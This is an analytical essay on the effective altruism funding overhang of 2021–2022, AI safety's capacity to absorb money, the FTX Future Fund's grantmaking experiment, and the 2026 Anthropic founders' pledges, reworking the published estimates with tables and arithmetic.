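# The effective altruism funding overhang of 2021–2022 and AI safety's capacity to absorb it

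## How much money there was: Benjamin Todd's estimates

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money or time, and then do it. Its donors pay for malaria nets, campaigns for farmed animals, pandemic preparation and AI safety, which is research and policy work to keep advanced AI from doing great harm. Two fortunes dominated its finances in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna were giving theirs away through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025). Sam Bankman-Fried and several colleagues had become rich much more suddenly, from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and also meant to give most of their money away.

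AI safety was a small field that received money from the first of these fortunes, and people in it hoped to receive money from the second. The field's absorptive capacity was how much extra it could spend in a given period before the results fell below what the money could achieve elsewhere or later. Many people in the effective altruism movement thought AI safety had already reached that limit. They spoke of a funding overhang, meaning that more money was available for good projects than the people able to run them could use.

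The numbers behind that belief came mostly from one person. Benjamin Todd had co-founded 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with social impact, and in July 2021 he tried to count the movement's money and its members in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?*

### The July 2021 table

Todd counted committed capital, meaning wealth he expected its owners to give to effective altruist causes, even if they had not yet donated it or could not have sold it that day.

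| Donor | $ billions | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | 22.5 | 90% of Moskovitz's net worth, which Forbes put at $25 billion |
| FTX team | 16.5 | Chiefly Bankman-Fried, whom Forbes put at $16.2 billion |
| Donors who follow GiveWell, a charity evaluator (without Good Ventures) | 3.3 | Present value of about $100 million a year |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 | A guess, possibly far too low |
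| Founders Pledge (entrepreneurs) | 0.8 | 25% of $3.1 billion pledged |
| Giving What We Can (mostly ordinary earners) | 0.5 | $2.3 billion pledged, with 80% assumed to drop out |
| Other medium-sized donors | 0.5 | A guess |
| Total | 46.1 | |

Todd said the figures were "mainly estimated off the top of my head", that he had not had them checked, and that the total could easily be wrong by $10 billion. He made at least one slip, valuing $100 million a year at $3.3 billion when his 4% discount rate gives $2.5 billion. This has little effect on the total, 85% of which comes from the top two lines.

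Almost half of Bankman-Fried's $16.2 billion dated from that same month, when a private funding round valued FTX at $18 billion and Forbes raised its estimate of his wealth by $7.9 billion. Todd warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a market crash or if a competitor displaced it, and that the founders, who held most of the shares, would probably crash the price if they tried to sell a large fraction. He still counted the FTX fortune at roughly full value, without discounting it for either risk or for the chance that the donors would change their minds. By contrast, he assumed that 80% of the money pledged through Giving What We Can would never arrive.

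Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022) reported that Bankman-Fried's wealth, by then estimated at $24 billion, was nearly wiped out when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) said that a movement's leaders should stop making claims like the one that donors had "committed" $46 billion. It also cited an interview from that October in which Bankman-Fried said he had not set up an endowment because "I'm not liquid enough". The objection to the word "committed" is fair. Todd's notes on the table made clear that the money was paper wealth, but the headline figure spread much more widely than the notes.

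A different objection is that Todd's estimates were too narrow because they left out donors like Bill Gates, who are not part of the movement but fund things effective altruists often endorse. *Questioning the new “EA is funding constrained” narrative* points out that the Gates Foundation's endowment was $67.3 billion in 2022 and that more than half of its spending went to global health and development. Including Gates would greatly increase the estimate of money available for malaria but add little for AI safety, which had no outside giver of that size.

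Ugarte, in *Dissecting EA's Balance Sheet*, found Todd's total roughly right but updated some of the entries. The total also changed quickly. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the movement's originators, wrote in *EA and the current funding situation* in May 2022 that Open Philanthropy had potential assets of $14 billion two years earlier. In *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'*, also from 2022, Todd wrote that falling technology and cryptocurrency prices had reversed part of the gain, though he thought projects still faced a lower bar for funding than before 2019. Inside Philanthropy reported that Moskovitz's published net worth fell from $21 billion to $12 billion in the twelve months to November 2022. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that such figures left out money already held in foundations.

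### Spending, people and AI safety's share

Todd compared the $46.1 billion with annual spending of about $420 million. Open Philanthropy accounted for around 60% of that spending, GiveWell's other donors for 20%, and everyone else for the rest. He described total spending as "just over 1%" of committed capital, but it is 0.9%. At a 2020 meeting of the movement's leaders, the median view was that donors should give away 3% a year, which would have been about $1.4 billion of the $46.1 billion.

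The low rate is partly due to mismatched dates. Todd divided a spending estimate from early 2020, based largely on grants from 2017 to 2019, by wealth in mid-2021. In early 2020 he had thought longtermist donors, those concerned mainly with improving the long-run future, were spending nearer 3% of their capital, but that capital then jumped. Open Philanthropy had also deliberately held its grants at roughly $200–300 million a year since 2017 so that it could evaluate its progress and build up staff before expanding. The FTX founders had no foundation yet and were giving only millions. So some of the apparent surplus was money that donors had not yet tried to spend, which is weaker evidence that the field couldn't absorb more than if they had looked for projects and found none.

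In the wider world of philanthropy the sums were modest. The Hewlett Foundation alone paid out $529 million in 2021, as Inside Philanthropy noted.

Todd based his estimate of the number of people on an analysis of the movement's annual survey by the research group Rethink Priorities. It estimated that there were about 6,500 active members in 2019, with a 90% interval from 4,700 to 10,000. Todd added 14% growth to reach 7,400. "Active" is a loose standard here, covering everyone who rated their own engagement at three or more out of five. Only about 2,600 would have chosen four or five.

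Todd based his case for a widening gap on growth rates. He guessed that committed capital had been about $10 billion in 2015, which meant it had grown 4.6-fold by July 2021. He gave this as 37% a year over five years, but the period is closer to six years, which makes the rate about 29%. Both rates are higher than the growth in membership, which was 10–20% a year between 2018 and 2020, and in spending, which was about 21% a year since 2015.

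The following month, in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), Todd estimated how much of this was reaching AI safety. Of $416 million spent in 2019, he attributed $40 million, just under 10%, to reducing risks from AI. Global health received $185 million, farm animal welfare $55 million and biosecurity $41 million. People were distributed quite differently, with about 18% of the most engaged members working on AI (some 430 people by his estimate) and 6% on global poverty.

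Todd then valued a year of anyone's work at $100,000, a rate he said could be off by a factor of ten. At that rate, the labour in AI safety was worth $43 million a year, compared with $40 million in grants, and he described the field as balanced. This is consistent with a funding overhang because he was comparing two annual flows, which left out the money donors had not yet given. In 2019 the surplus was in donors' portfolios rather than in AI safety itself, and it would affect the field only when they tried to spend it.

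The people advising the movement's donors wanted more of its resources to go to AI. Respondents at the 2020 leaders' meeting thought AI should get 28% of the movement's money and labour combined, while Todd put the actual share at 13%. He acknowledged that staff of longtermist organisations were over-represented at that meeting. He also suggested why spending on AI safety had started slowly. Biosecurity was already a profession, so donors could fund people outside the movement to work on it. AI safety had no such community, so deploying money there had taken longer.

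### The overhang worked out

To show what the imbalance meant, Todd used what he called "semi-made-up numbers". He supposed that donors could draw 2% of their capital every year for ever without shrinking it, and that they would employ 30% of the movement's members at an average cost of $100,000. The overhang is what remains:

overhang = 2% × capital − 30% × members × cost per person

For 2015, Todd used figures of $10 billion in capital and 2,500 employees. The capital would yield $200 million a year and the employees would cost $75 million, leaving $125 million. For 2021, he rounded up to $50 billion and 7,500 employees. The capital would yield $1 billion a year and the employees would cost $225 million, leaving $775 million, about six times as much as in 2015.

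The obvious test is to remove FTX's $16.5 billion, which reduces the total from $46.1 billion to $29.6 billion. One can then double the cost per person, since experienced researchers and managers may well cost $200,000, and use the $12 billion figure for Moskovitz's wealth published in November 2022.

| Case | Capital, $ billions | Yield at 2%, $ millions | Payroll, $ millions | Left over, $ millions |
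|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd's 2021 illustration | 50.0 | 1,000 | 225 | 775 |
| Without FTX | 29.6 | 592 | 225 | 367 |
| Without FTX, pay doubled | 29.6 | 592 | 450 | 142 |
| Without FTX, Moskovitz at $12 billion | 17.9 | 358 | 225 | 133 |
| The same, pay doubled | 17.9 | 358 | 450 | −92 |

Without FTX's money, the surplus is about half as large. It becomes a deficit only if Moskovitz's wealth also collapses and pay doubles, and that case is too pessimistic if Karnofsky was right about the money already in foundations. So the claim that the movement had more money than it could spend on employing its own members did not depend on Bankman-Fried's fortune.

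The 2% spending rate affects the estimate at least as much as FTX does. Todd explained in a footnote that donors who meant to use up their capital over 30 years could spend 3–4% a year. At 4%, the $29.6 billion left without FTX yields $1,184 million a year, more than he had imagined for the whole $50 billion. That rate suits Moskovitz and Tuna better than a perpetual one, because they want to give everything away in their lifetimes. For FTX, even 2% was generous. Todd based it on the record of portfolios made up mainly of ordinary shares and on the dividends from global stocks. A stake in a private exchange produces no comparable income until the owner sells it and buys something else. Todd had just explained why the founders could not sell much.

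The cost side is the weaker half of the calculation. Todd subtracted only the salaries of the movement's own members, while much of the real spending went on things like malaria prevention. The movement was already spending $420 million a year, nearly twice the hypothetical payroll. Subtracting that instead reduces the surplus to $580 million with FTX and $172 million without it. Todd also expected Moskovitz and Tuna to need to give about $1 billion a year fairly soon, which would use up the entire yield.

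He also tried a second method, comparing the value of the capital with the value of the people. If a member's work is worth $50,000 to $500,000 a year and 20 years of career remain, each member is worth $1–10 million, and all 7,400 together are worth $7.4–74 billion. His central figure was $20 billion, against nearly $50 billion in capital. That would make effective altruism unusual, because in most economies human capital is worth more than physical capital. But his tenfold range for the value of a year's work puts the top of his estimate well above $50 billion, so this method can't show which is larger.

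As a rough estimate, if donors had spent Todd's $1 billion a year and given AI the 28% that the leaders favoured, AI safety would have received $280 million a year, seven times its 2019 funding. Without FTX, it would have received $166 million a year, still four times the 2019 figure. The field had about 430 people, who would have had to find uses for the money.

Todd's tables don't show whether the movement could have employed 2,250 people. Multiplying that number by an average salary assumes that 2,250 jobs worth funding exist and that somebody can set them up, and Todd thought the scarce people were those able to run large projects and judge grants. He also didn't divide the committed capital by cause. The $3.3 billion from GiveWell's donors was never going to AI safety, and he was confident of an overhang only in longtermist work and in building up the movement. A fortune given away over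 40 years is much easier for a field to absorb than the same fortune given away over five, and in 2021 only a handful of donors could know how quickly the money would come.

### The Anthropic pledges of 2026

All seven co-founders of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* used the same arithmetic to estimate the value of these pledges. Based on a Forbes estimate that each founder held about 1.8% of the company, it put the total at $37.8 billion, already nearly four times Moskovitz's estimated fortune.

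Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KQED. The company has pledged 5% of its shares, separately from its founders' pledges. If each founder still held 1.8%, the founders' pledges would now be worth about $150 billion. New shares issued since March will have diluted their stakes, but even a 25% reduction would leave about $113 billion, more than twice the total in Todd's table. At his 2% rate, that would provide over $2 billion a year.

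This wealth is more concentrated than the wealth of 2021. Todd's total rested on two main fortunes, while all of this money depends on Anthropic's share price. If the company's valuation fell back to its March level, the pledges would lose three quarters of their value. The money is also slow to become available. Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, but insiders at a newly listed company usually agree not to sell for about six months, which in this case would run to May 2027.

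Anthropic differs from FTX. It has a product and revenue, and Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer that nobody would claw back donations of honestly earned shares even if the AI industry collapsed. But nobody can force donors to keep their promises. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, said that the very rich tend to give modestly at first because they are busy, although he expects the founders to honour their pledges in the end.

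This is also less clearly effective altruist money. Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who lead the company, have distanced themselves from the movement, and donations may go to bed nets or political campaigns as readily as to AI safety. The founders may have more to give than AI safety has ever seen, but some of the likeliest recipients in the field will not take it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Moskovitz's Facebook shares raised no such difficulty for an organisation that tests AI models.

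## What people argued the money should change

Effective altruists had begun arguing about the movement's new wealth well before FTX failed. In May 2022, MacAskill made the fullest case for spending more in *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*. He had a stake in the answer because he was on the team of the Future Fund, which the FTX founders had launched that February to make longtermist grants. However, he wrote in a personal capacity and referred to the fund in the third person.

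### MacAskill's case for ambition

MacAskill recalled that in 2013 about a dozen people at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which he had co-founded, worked in the basement of an Oxford estate agent. Starting salaries were £15,000, and at first the organisation could pay its staff only because he had lent it his life savings of £7,000. He argued that the habits formed then no longer suited a movement with the prospect of tens of billions of dollars.

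He saw two ways to fail. People could do harm with the money, or spend most of it on projects below the funding bar, which is the cost-effectiveness of the last grant worth making. Or they could think too small and leave it unused. He thought the second failure was more likely, and called for "judicious ambition".

He argued in part that nobody gets blamed for not founding an organisation. He asked whether anyone would be berating him if he had not given a talk at MIT in 2012 about earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate more. He met Bankman-Fried on that visit, so the example is less convincing in hindsight. He also pointed to the Gates Foundation, which gives away about $6 billion a year, more than any other foundation. By his count, its assets had still tripled since 2000 to $316 billion, including money that Warren Buffett had pledged but not yet given.

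MacAskill supposed that the movement aimed to spend only the return on its capital. At 5% a year after inflation, he put that return at about $2 billion. This implies capital of $40 billion, a little less than Todd's $46.1 billion. The Future Fund hoped to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in 2022. MacAskill calculated that if it gave away $300 million, it would still fall $1.2 billion short of the annual return on the wealth of just two FTX founders, Bankman-Fried with $24 billion and Gary Wang with $5.9 billion.

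That shortfall depends heavily on the assumptions used. Todd had assumed a return of 2%. A commenter on the forum version of the post, *EA and the current funding situation*, noted that FTX's valuation probably dated from a share sale in January. Shares in Coinbase, a publicly traded rival exchange, had since fallen about 62%.

| Assumption | Two founders' wealth, $ billions | Annual return, $ millions | Shortfall after $300 million of grants, $ millions |
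|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's figures | 29.9 | 1,495 | 1,195 |
| Return of 2% | 29.9 | 598 | 298 |
| Wealth down 62%, like Coinbase | 11.4 | 568 | 268 |
| Both changes | 11.4 | 227 | −73 |

With both changes, the Future Fund would have been spending slightly more than the return.

MacAskill described himself as unusually sympathetic to patient philanthropy and cited a simple model by the economist Philip Trammell. Under the model, a donor living at a moderately influential time should spend 2.4% of their capital a year, or 0.83% if they expect that influence to hold steady for about fifty more years before falling to a tenth of its level. On $40 billion, those rates come to $960 million and $332 million a year, though MacAskill offered them only as illustrations. He also guessed that the Future Fund's $300 million might be 30% of everything the movement gave in 2022. That would put the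 total at $1 billion, so by Trammell's model the movement was already about to spend enough.

The case for spending much faster therefore needs another reason. One possible reason is the belief that transformative AI will arrive soon, which MacAskill said should push the rate up, though he did not think the coming decade was dramatically more likely to be pivotal than the 2070s. Another is what he called option value. Donors can always decide not to fund an organisation that could use a lot of money, but if nobody has built one, donors who later want to spend quickly will have to wait. I find this the most persuasive of his reasons for AI safety, since he admitted that AI risk was among the areas with "fewer or no existing organisations that could productively use such sums of money".

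He also argued that donors had a reason to wait with AI in particular, since they might one day want to spend enormous sums on computing power in the run-up to human-level AI.

In the meantime he wanted the movement to care less about frugality and more about saving time. He also wanted it to put more value than before on projects that could grow, even if they were less cost-effective, and on trying things out instead of doing desk research. One commenter objected that a movement that stops putting cost-effectiveness first is no longer effective altruism. The commenter suggested arguing instead that the best use of $10,000 is often not the best use of $10 million, because a small project may run out of people to help. On this view, donors with more money should still look for the most cost-effective project, but at the scale they can now afford.

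### Cheap trials and the return on recruitment

MacAskill gave a toy example to show why donors should fund many small experiments. Suppose they make 100 grants of $100,000 each, costing $10 million in total, and 99 achieve nothing. The other grant uncovers a project that can absorb $100 million and does 20% more good per dollar than the least valuable grants the donors would otherwise make. Moving $100 million from those grants to the project adds as much good as another $20 million of them would, which is twice what the trials cost.

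In general, the expected gain from each trial is:

gain = chance of success × money absorbed × margin over last-dollar spending − cost of the trial

With MacAskill's numbers, this is 1% × $100 million × 20% − $100,000, or $100,000 per trial. The trials break even at a 0.5% success rate and lose money below it. At his 1% success rate, they also lose money if the successful project can absorb less than $50 million or beats last-dollar spending by less than 10%.

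Fifty million dollars is more than the $40 million that Todd thought the whole AI safety field received in 2019. In an October 2021 talk, published as 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, Todd said many of the movement's projects would struggle to spend more than $10 million a year effectively. A successful project of that size would have to run for five years to make up for the $50 million cost of the trials. People were then discussing "megaprojects" that could use $100 million a year, but Todd said he didn't know what they should be.

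The example is pessimistic in assuming that 99 grants achieve nothing, but it also assumes, optimistically, that none does harm and that the donors can recognise the success. MacAskill praised No Lean Season, a development charity that closed after a randomised trial found less impact than its founders had hoped. The charity had also had to end its relationship with a partner organisation. AI safety research rarely gets such a clear result.

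MacAskill's case for recruitment relied much more on FTX. He wrote that the movement had generated more than $30 billion from about $200 million spent on community building, a return of 150 to 1. Bankman-Fried's and Wang's fortunes alone came to $29.9 billion. Marking them down in line with Coinbase would have cut the ratio to below 60 to 1, and the bankruptcy that November wiped out nearly all of the return. In a footnote, he said that even someone sceptical of another FTX should expect much more than 10 to 1. A return of 10 to 1 would take only $2 billion from other donors, and he knew of one unconnected billionaire and several people on course to give hundreds of millions. That figure is believable, although it too counts money that people had not yet given.

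MacAskill also argued that if a few huge successes account for most of the movement's impact, its past average will very likely understate the true average. This holds for a record that doesn't yet include a huge success, but the record he used already included one, and a single lucky success can easily make the average too high.

He also calculated that a $200 introductory retreat pays for itself if it has a 1 in 500,000 chance of inspiring somebody to donate $100 million. A commenter pointed out that housing alone would cost about $200. At $2,000 the required chance is still only 1 in 50,000, so the price hardly matters. The calculation doesn't account for possible harm, which MacAskill explicitly set aside. The recruit who best supported MacAskill's optimism turned out to be defrauding customers.

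### Objections to free spending

George Rosenfeld thought most of the spending was probably justified, but in April 2022 he had set out two worries about it, one of which was how it looked. Local groups were paying for weekly restaurant dinners and all-expenses-paid student retreats, and he was defending this spending more often than the movement's ideas. Some of the complaints came from committed members.

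Rosenfeld also worried that the money could distort people's judgement. A first-year student who started a longtermist group could expect pay, flights to conferences and generous resources. He asked how much time that student would spend looking for flaws in longtermism, and said he had met organisers who weren't convinced by it but went where the funding was. Longtermism also had the weakest feedback of the movement's causes, so people would struggle to notice if they were wrong.

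MacAskill took appearances seriously, calling a bad reputation one of the leading existential risks to the community. He thought the worst cases were unforced errors, such as joking about money or choosing luxurious surroundings on a university campus. He also thought frugality had put off capable people who did not want to live on rice and beans. He offered Bankman-Fried, who was vegan and drove a Corolla, as a good example. MacAskill had just explained that frugality is evidence of sincerity because it is hard to fake, but a billionaire can drive a modest car without making any sacrifice.

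He wanted a wider range of funders, which he thought would protect people's judgement. He cited the Future Fund's regranting programme, which gave outside individuals budgets from which to recommend grants. The programme increased the number of people choosing grants, but the money still came from FTX.

Ben Kuhn, who worked at a growing company and had been thinking about how such companies decay, replied later in May that the biggest danger was grift. He thought the movement could tolerate losing half the money to people who cared only about money, because it would still be half as effective and the best projects are many times better than the rest. His greater concern was that such people also want power. They rise faster than colleagues who put the mission first, prefer to work with others who won't expose them, and control what their superiors hear. Honest people then leave, and the organisation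 ends up closer to 100% grift than 50%. Kuhn's evidence was a few second-hand remarks and one grantee who admitted having a tenuous case for impact. He still thought the extra funding was probably good overall.

Oliver Habryka, who ran the online forum LessWrong, made a related argument in the comments on *EA and the current funding situation*. He expected the money to reward deception and attract people willing to deceive. He also feared that he had begun to ask which plans could absorb the money instead of which were most likely to work.

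MacAskill's post only partly answered this concern. He worried that easy money would keep mediocre projects alive, and he expected donors not to renew many of their first grants. He also said the Future Fund had rejected over 95% of applications to its open call. That rejection rate shows the money was hard to get, but not that the fund could tell a sincere applicant from a skilful one. All of them were also looking for deception among grant recipients while donors were committing the fraud.

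*The funding conversation we left unfinished*, posted in December 2025 as people began to expect money from Anthropic, argues that FTX's collapse cut this debate short. It quotes an April 2022 post about applicants who boasted of pretending to care about a cause, and about online groups devoted to gaming grant applications. These are again second-hand reports, with no count of how many grants went to such people. One reader commented that the problem is hard to solve because the most valuable grants often go to untested people with unfamiliar ideas. Funders find these applicants hardest to judge, so these applicants can mislead them most easily. The reader suggested asking applicants to show useful work that nobody else was doing.

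MacAskill's remedy of having more funders would help less with Anthropic's money than it might seem, because the donors all depend on the same shares. Another commenter worried that grantmakers would avoid supporting campaigns to pause AI development if their donors still held shares in AI companies. *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, from 2026, described feeling "back in the FTX era", but stressed that Anthropic is a legitimate company and disclaimed any suspicion of fraud.

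MacAskill's reassessment after the collapse was about ethics. He wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that he used to think worries about people misusing effective altruist ideas were speculative and unlikely to come true, but that he "was probably wrong". He promised to think about what should change but did not withdraw his case for spending more.

### A surplus or a moving bar

One of MacAskill's claims was out of date within months. He had written that GiveWell would have more money than it could use even if it lowered its bar from eight to five times the cost-effectiveness of giving cash to poor households. In the middle of the year, GiveWell (2022) announced that it had gone from a surplus to a shortage in as little as six months. It expected to raise $500–600 million and had found up to $750 million of grants at least six times as good as cash. Funding was already tightening months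 before FTX failed, because falling markets had led Open Philanthropy to cut its planned giving to GiveWell that year from $500 million to $350 million.

The markets were only part of the reason. GiveWell's list of grants had also grown by half, from about $500 million the year before. Some of that growth came from including grants weaker than those of 2021, most of which were at least eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. But GiveWell had also added researchers and encouraged charities to expand into neglected places, including parts of Nigeria. A funder can evidently reduce a surplus by looking harder for ways to use it, though this is easier when the programme hands out malaria nets than when it needs scarce researchers.

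In July Todd asked people to stop saying "funding overhang", a term he had helped to popularise. He had already said in his October 2021 talk that using it was probably a mistake, because it made funding sound easy to get. He now objected that it implied a correct amount of money, beyond which more would be useless. He preferred to imagine donors ranking every opportunity over several decades and funding the best ones until the money ran out. The last grant funded would set the bar for how good an opportunity had to be. In this picture, more money lowers the bar and better opportunities raise it, but extra money can always fund something worthwhile.

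By Todd's account, GiveWell's bar was about 10 times cash in 2015, 7 in 2021 and 8 in 2022. GiveWell itself said it would probably raise its bar from 6 to 10, a much sharper change. For longtermist work, Todd's guesses, in arbitrary units, were 10 in 2015, 2 in 2021 and 3 in 2022. These figures imply that the longtermist bar fell by 80% between 2015 and 2021, while GiveWell's fell by 30%. Todd thought a change by a factor of two rarely affected anyone's decisions, but a factor of five or ten could.

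A rising bar also weakens the case for MacAskill's cheap trials. If the bar is 6 times cash, a project worth 120% of last-dollar spending is worth 7.2 times cash. If the bar then rises to 10 times cash, the donors should not fund the project, and they lose everything they spent on the trials.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in Oxford, defended the term in *What I mean by "funding overhang"*. He pictured a flow of people willing to do projects and a flow of money to pay for them. Many academic fields have more qualified people than the money can support, so extra money allows more of them to be hired. He thought longtermist work was in the opposite position. Extra money might raise salaries but would lead to few more people being hired, while an extra person with a good project could usually find funding without displacing anyone else.

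The money still had value, because donors could keep it until there were more good projects. In the comments on Todd's post, Cotton-Barratt said he was happy for people to treat the value of spending more right away as roughly zero, but not the value of having more money overall. He suggested, as a very rough figure, that having another $1 million might reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe by one in ten million.

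Todd and Cotton-Barratt agreed about most of the facts. Todd's bar is the better guide for a donor considering a particular grant, but Cotton-Barratt's picture is more useful for judging absorptive capacity because it separates what money can do this year from what it might do later. It also predicts that if AI safety had an overhang, a moderate fall in donors' wealth would have led to few job losses in the field.

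In his 2021 talk, Todd had said he would often prefer someone well suited to making grants, or to founding or managing projects, over a donor giving millions of dollars a year, and in some cases over one giving more than $10 million. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post added that only applicants who meet an organisation's hiring standard reduce an overhang. Cotton-Barratt agreed, but said that meeting the standard depended heavily on how well people knew the field and whether anyone could match them to the right role.

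## The FTX Future Fund's trial of fast grantmaking

For a little over eight months in 2022, the FTX Future Fund tried to give away a great deal of money with only a handful of the grantmakers Todd thought were scarce. It started with a team of four: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan, MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, its chief executive, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. Bankman-Fried supplied most of the money, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made major contributions.

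In its launch announcement that February, the FTX Future Fund (2022) promised to grant at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. It was particularly keen on projects that could grow to use tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year productively. But the team's main goal for 2022 was to learn how to give money away at scale. They planned "bold and decisive tests" of several methods and would expand the ones that worked.

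### How each channel worked

For the open call, the fund published a list of project ideas and accepted applications from anyone for three weeks, until 21 March. Applicants were asked how much money their project could productively use each year at its largest. Founders of new organisations also had to send a one-minute video. Reviewers scored each application out of ten, and the team and its advisers then debated the plausible ones, aiming to decide most cases within 14 days.

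Regranting relied on other people to find projects. When the FTX Future Fund (2022) announced this programme, it had already invited 21 regrantors, and by April it had more than 100. Each had a budget of $100,000 to a few million dollars to use within about six months. Regrantors found projects, dealt with the recipients and sent recommendations to the fund. Its staff checked these mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, usually replied within 72 hours, and arranged the payments. The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, taking into account whether it later supported projects they had started. Another 50 or 60 "grant recommenders" could suggest grants through a short form but had no budget.

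The staff also made grants directly to projects they knew about and thought were good. They didn't regard this as a test of a new method, because Beckstead had done similar work at Open Philanthropy.

The launch announcement also described a plan for active grantmaking, in which the fund would recruit founders for projects it wanted to see. The team said this could well become their main focus for the year. If AI safety was short of founders, active grantmaking was the method most likely to help, but by June the team had only started planning and recruiting for one such start-up.

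### The first $132 million

The FTX Future Fund (2022) reported in its first public update that by June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

| Channel | All grants | $ millions | AI grants | $ millions | Biosecurity grants | $ millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | 69 | 27 | 15 | 5 | 16 | 12 |
| Regranting | 168 | 31 | 60 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| Staff | 25 | 73 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 18 |
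| Total | 262 | 132 | 76 | 20 | 30 | 30 |

The fund rounded its figures, so the dollar columns don't add up exactly. Elsewhere in the update, it gave the open call's total as $26 million.

More than half the money went out through grants made by the fund's own staff, the channel that didn't test a new method. The two largest were $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which makes longtermist grants of its own, and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, pointed out that the fund's leaders had close ties to some of its recipients. Beckstead and MacAskill were both advisers to Longview, and MacAskill had co-founded the Centre. The fund screened its regrantors' recommendations for conflicts of interest, but these two grants totaled nearly as much as all the regrants combined.

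The open call drew over 1,700 applications, or about 425 for each of the four original team members, and the fund accepted 4% of them. The first reviewers gave about 20% of applications a score of six or more. The fund accepted 18% of those, which made up about 61 of the 69 successful applications, so an application that the first reviewer scored below six had very little chance.

Regranting was also unevenly spread. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had used up their budgets and received more. Eleven grants of at least $500,000 accounted for $23 million of the $31 million regranted. The fund had set aside over $100 million for regranting in the six months from April. About two fifths of the way through that period, regrantors had used less than a third of the money.

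Grantmaking then slowed. Kahn reported that the fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September, $28 million more than in the June update. In June the team had expected to make another $25 million of grants soon, which could account for nearly all of the increase. The fund had met its minimum target but reached just over half of the $300 million that MacAskill had used in his calculations in May. The slowdown doesn't prove that the fund was running out of good projects, because it had closed the open call and decided not to hold another for the time being.

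### How the fund judged itself

The June update compared what the team had hoped for with what they thought had happened.

| Channel | Hope | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Open call | Founders from outside the movement start projects | Worse than expected |
| Open call | People launch massively scalable projects | Worse than expected |
| Open call | People in the movement propose ambitious new ideas | Somewhat better than expected |
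| Open call | It takes little staff time | Worse: about twice as long as hoped |
| Regranting | It finds projects the staff did not know about | Better than expected |
| Regranting | It launches projects and brings in new people | Promising, but too early to tell |
| Regranting | It avoids wasteful grants | Better than expected, but too early to tell |
| Regranting | It takes little staff time | As expected: less than half the open call's time per dollar |

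The first two verdicts matter most for absorptive capacity. The team had hoped to hear from people, such as technology founders, who had read about existential risk but never worked on it. Most of the promising applications instead came from people already in the field or in the effective altruism movement. Some applicants asked for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars, but the team wanted projects that would start small and expand once they showed signs of working. They described the result as "massive project applications but not really the massively scalable project applications" they had hoped for.

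This is weak evidence that the missing founders did not exist, because the fund would have needed to stay open for longer to hear from strangers. A commenter on the update doubted that three weeks was long enough for somebody outside the movement, with a full-time job, to develop a fundable idea. Another, who followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, had not heard of the fund until mid-April, after the deadline. In the comments on the FTX Future Fund's launch announcement, administrators at several University of California campuses asked for its address or proof of its charitable status so that they could process proposals, and one institution's security settings blocked the application form.

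Regranting did better on the fund's own criteria. Most of the grants went to opportunities that the staff thought they would otherwise have missed. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund the student, Braden Leach, to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, so Leach could choose it over a pending offer from a law firm.

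The claim that regranting saved time is less secure. The fund counted its own team's hours per dollar, and a commenter asked whether its estimates of value for time also included the regrantors' hours. If skilled grantmakers are scarce, moving the work from four employees to 100 part-timers helps only when the part-timers have time to spare. To show that the regrants weren't wasteful, the fund said it would probably have been happy to make about 80% of them, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. This shows that regrantors and staff judged grants similarly, but the staff's judgment was one of the things that needed testing.

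The team made these judgements within about four months of the launch, when hardly any grantee could have finished much work. They also had no comparison group. One commenter suggested waiting a few years and then comparing applicants just above the fund's cut-off with those just below it, since a large difference in outcomes between two similar groups would probably be due to the money.

The fund had partly randomised who took part in its different regranting programmes, to try several versions and to avoid quarrels over who got in. Comparing regrantors with grant recommenders could have shown whether giving people a budget leads them to find more or better projects, but not what the grants achieved, because the fund didn't choose grant recipients at random.

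The team planned to review the programme and the quality of its grants more systematically in October, and was developing a standard way to estimate cost-effectiveness. FTX failed the next month. It seems that the fund never published the review and that nobody has since published a study of the grantees. MacAskill's case for cheap trials depended on donors recognising the rare success and expanding it, and the fund did not last long enough to do either.

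### What AI safety received

AI was the most common subject of the fund's grants but received only 15% of the money. The 76 AI grants averaged about $260,000, while the 30 biosecurity grants averaged $1 million. Two large grants raised the AI average considerably. One was $5 million to Ought, a non-profit building a language-model research assistant called Elicit. The fund hoped Ought's work would show how people could supervise AI by checking the steps of its reasoning. The other, the staff's only AI grant, was also worth about $5 million. The remaining 74 grants totaled roughly $10 million, an average of $135,000 each.

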